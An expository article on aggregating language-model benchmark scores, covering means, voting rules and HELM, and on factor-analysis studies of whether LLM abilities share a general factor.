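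Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, re-ranked four leaderboards from May 2021 using the geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline rose from 16th to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. DeBERTa remained the best model on both. The order did not change on XTREME or XGLUE, two multilingual benchmarks whose scores were further apart. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

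The change of mean does not explain the rise of the human baseline, though. Their calculations also include the diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the leaderboard averages. Here are the scores with and without them:

| | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, arithmetic mean of the eight tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| SuperGLUE, geometric mean of the eight tasks | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| SuperGLUE, arithmetic mean with the two diagnostic sets | 89.4 | 88.3 |
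| SuperGLUE, geometric mean with the two diagnostic sets (published) | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| GLUE, arithmetic mean of the nine tasks | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| GLUE, geometric mean of the nine tasks | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| GLUE, geometric mean as published | 86.9 | 86.3 |

On SuperGLUE, under either mean, people lead if the diagnostic sets are included and DeBERTa leads if they are not. On GLUE, the published comparison seems to include the diagnostic set for the models but not for people, because the human figure is exactly the geometric mean of the ordinary scores, while DeBERTa's is four points below that mean of its own scores. Without the diagnostic set, people still trail DeBERTa by about four points. The choice of tests therefore decided who came first, and the choice of mean made little difference.

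Another approach is to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, applied five voting rules to 30 GLUE entries and 22 SuperGLUE entries:

- Plurality counts how many tasks a system wins.
- Borda gives a system one point for every system it beats on each task. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends this rule because the ideal compromise between rankings can take too long to compute.
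- Dowdall gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.
- Copeland compares systems in pairs. A system wins a pairing if it does better on more tasks, and its score is its wins minus its losses.
- Minimax favours the system whose worst defeat in such a pairing is smallest.

They also tried the geometric mean and a measure of how far a system falls short of 95 on each task. On GLUE, all seven alternatives ranked the same system first as the arithmetic mean did. On SuperGLUE, four did, while Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland ranked a different system first. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places on GLUE. Under Plurality and Dowdall it came second, because people had the best score on several tasks.

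Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between the full rankings, but these are hard to believe. On SuperGLUE, Borda and the arithmetic mean share the same top five systems, six of the top seven, and the same bottom seven. With 22 systems, that much agreement implies a rank correlation of at least 0.4, but the paper reports 0.24. The results for the leaders are more reliable.

Voting also has drawbacks. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with another. Under Borda and Dowdall, adding a new system can reverse the order of two others, which can't happen with an arithmetic mean. When the researchers added the GLUE systems to the leaderboard one at a time, such reversals occurred eight or nine times on average.

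The median is harder to raise than the mean by working on one task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that a higher score on any task helps a developer under the mean, but under the median it helps only if it crosses the middle score needed to win. Microsoft's new WNLI method, which added 2.7 points to the GLUE mean, would have added only 1.4 to the median of the best model of May 2019, bringing it to 89.0, compared with 92.4 for the crowdworkers.

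### Reporting a table

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by giving no single score. Shavrina and Malykh mention KILT, a set of tasks that depend on looking up facts, which reports each task separately. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, tests models in many scenarios, such as answering questions, summarizing news and detecting toxic comments. Where possible, it measures accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency in each scenario. Readers can then see when a model is accurate but sensitive to typos, which an average of accuracies would not show.

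People choosing a model still want a ranking, and HELM's leaderboard orders models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. This is Borda's rule in another form, so the ranking still depends on a choice about how to combine scores, but HELM also shows the underlying scores.

### How closely scores move together

A table is worth the trouble only if models that do well in one column do badly in another. Factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence, measures how far this is so. The simplest version assumes that each test score, after adjustment to a common scale, has two parts:

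*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ

Here *g* is a factor that all the tests share, λᵢ is the loading of test *i* (how strongly it depends on the factor), and *e*ᵢ is the part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the share of variance that the factor explains is the average of the squared loadings. If every loading is 0.8, every two tests correlate at 0.64 and the factor explains 64% of the variance. If the tests depend on several abilities, researchers need several factors.

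| Analysis | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | A general factor with 66%, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | One factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
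| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One component with 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Kearns counts only shared variance and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses principal component analysis, which treats all the variance as shared. But four of the five analyses found one dominant factor. For comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

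*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is the exception. It found three factors, which it identified as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). That is evidence against a single ability, which should not rise on some tests and fall on others. But the study had barely more models than tasks, and its main measure of fit was 0.70, where psychologists want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored above 3 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. The three factors were positively correlated, so a weaker general factor could lie behind them.

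Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They expected four abilities, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but could not get that statistical model to work. A model with a general factor and a single factor for knowledge and reading fitted well. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

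Nine of the 12 tests were sets of MMLU questions, so the result partly shows that parts of MMLU resemble one another. Scores on law, ethics and philosophy had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on health and medicine. Two sets of questions from a single subject, Elementary Mathematics, had a correlation of only 0.35, the lowest of all. Both sets were short, which made their scores noisy, but noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.8. We would expect the first correlation to be lower if the scores separated knowledge of law from knowledge of medicine, and the second to be higher if they measured one skill at elementary mathematics.

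The correlations on BIG-Bench Hard look better, with similar tasks correlating more strongly than dissimilar ones. Kearns found a correlation of 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects, and 0.11 between judging statements about sport and solving a puzzle about who is lying.

### Size, training and ability

A strong general factor can reflect something other than an ability. Among pupils aged 6 to 16, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all rise together because of age, and a factor analysis would find a strong first factor. Similarly, language models with more parameters, more training text and later release dates tend to do better on nearly everything, whether or not the tests require the same skill.

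Size is the easiest of these to check. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, with most of the gain below 10 billion parameters. Kearns estimated that size explains between 12% (the puzzle about lying) and 52% (turning a band's name into a joke) of the variation in scores on each BIG-Bench Hard task. If size were the only thing two tasks had in common, their correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with size, which is at most 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52. The actual average correlation between tasks was 0.64, so size can't be the whole explanation.

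Removing the estimated effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found among human intelligence tests. Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. His main evidence is that the single factor, with 72% of the shared variance, split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%, when he added size to the analysis and changed the scale of the scores. Changing the scale alone gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split came from the new scale. That scale stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On this data, whether models seem to have one ability or three depends on how the researcher measures accuracy gains.

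The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how well developers trained a model. Most developers use similar web text and methods, and many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac could not get data on enough models' training text to study its effect. They also could not say whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training material. Burnell and colleagues mention another possibility from research on people. Complex tasks use several abilities at once, so their scores can rise and fall together without one ability behind them all.

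### What could separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare models of the same size, trained on the same amount of similar text. Some of these models should still be better than others at almost everything if a general ability drives the scores, but most of the correlation should disappear if scale and data drive them. Kearns partly did this by removing the effect of size, which left a correlation of 0.48, but his models still differed in their training data.

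A second test is to change a model's training and see which scores change. A change that helps every task would suggest one ability, and one that helps some tasks at the expense of others would suggest several. Results so far mostly point to several. Instruction training raised some scores and lowered others in the data that Burnell and colleagues used, and in one encoder design, hiding more words during pretraining lowered the GLUE average and raised the score on a search benchmark. Both cases, however, compare quite different kinds of test. Joint training on GLUE's sentence-pair tasks mostly helped those with little training data, as we would expect if the tasks drew on a shared ability.

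A third test is prediction. A factor that reflects a real ability should predict scores on tasks that the analysis left out. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the factors from the other 18, fitted the predictions on the weaker four-fifths of the models, and predicted the scores of the strongest fifth. The average squared error was 3.56 using model size alone, 1.47 using five components from the other tasks' scores, and 1.16 using his own method, which combines size and factors. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant. Scores on other tasks clearly contain information that size does not, but he did not test whether one factor would have predicted as well as five. Prediction and factor analysis can also disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity gave conflicting answers about economic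 benchmarks.

Finally, researchers can widen the range of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) interprets the single factor it found as a sign that popular benchmarks repeat one another, and offers tests of more basic mental skills. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models in six areas of creative work. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance in scores, and 76.8% after controlling for general capability. If general capability explained why creative scores move together, controlling for it should have lowered that share much more. Either creative work draws on a common ability of its own, or the control was a weak measure of general capability.

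The cause of the general factor hardly matters for ranking models that differ widely. Ilić and Gignac estimate that their general factor accounts for 94% of the variation in the total score, so almost any sensible average would put such models in nearly the same order. The choice of tests matters much more among models of similar strength. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro. That correlation may rest on as few as five models, but it is a reason not to choose a model for writing code based on a small lead in an average.
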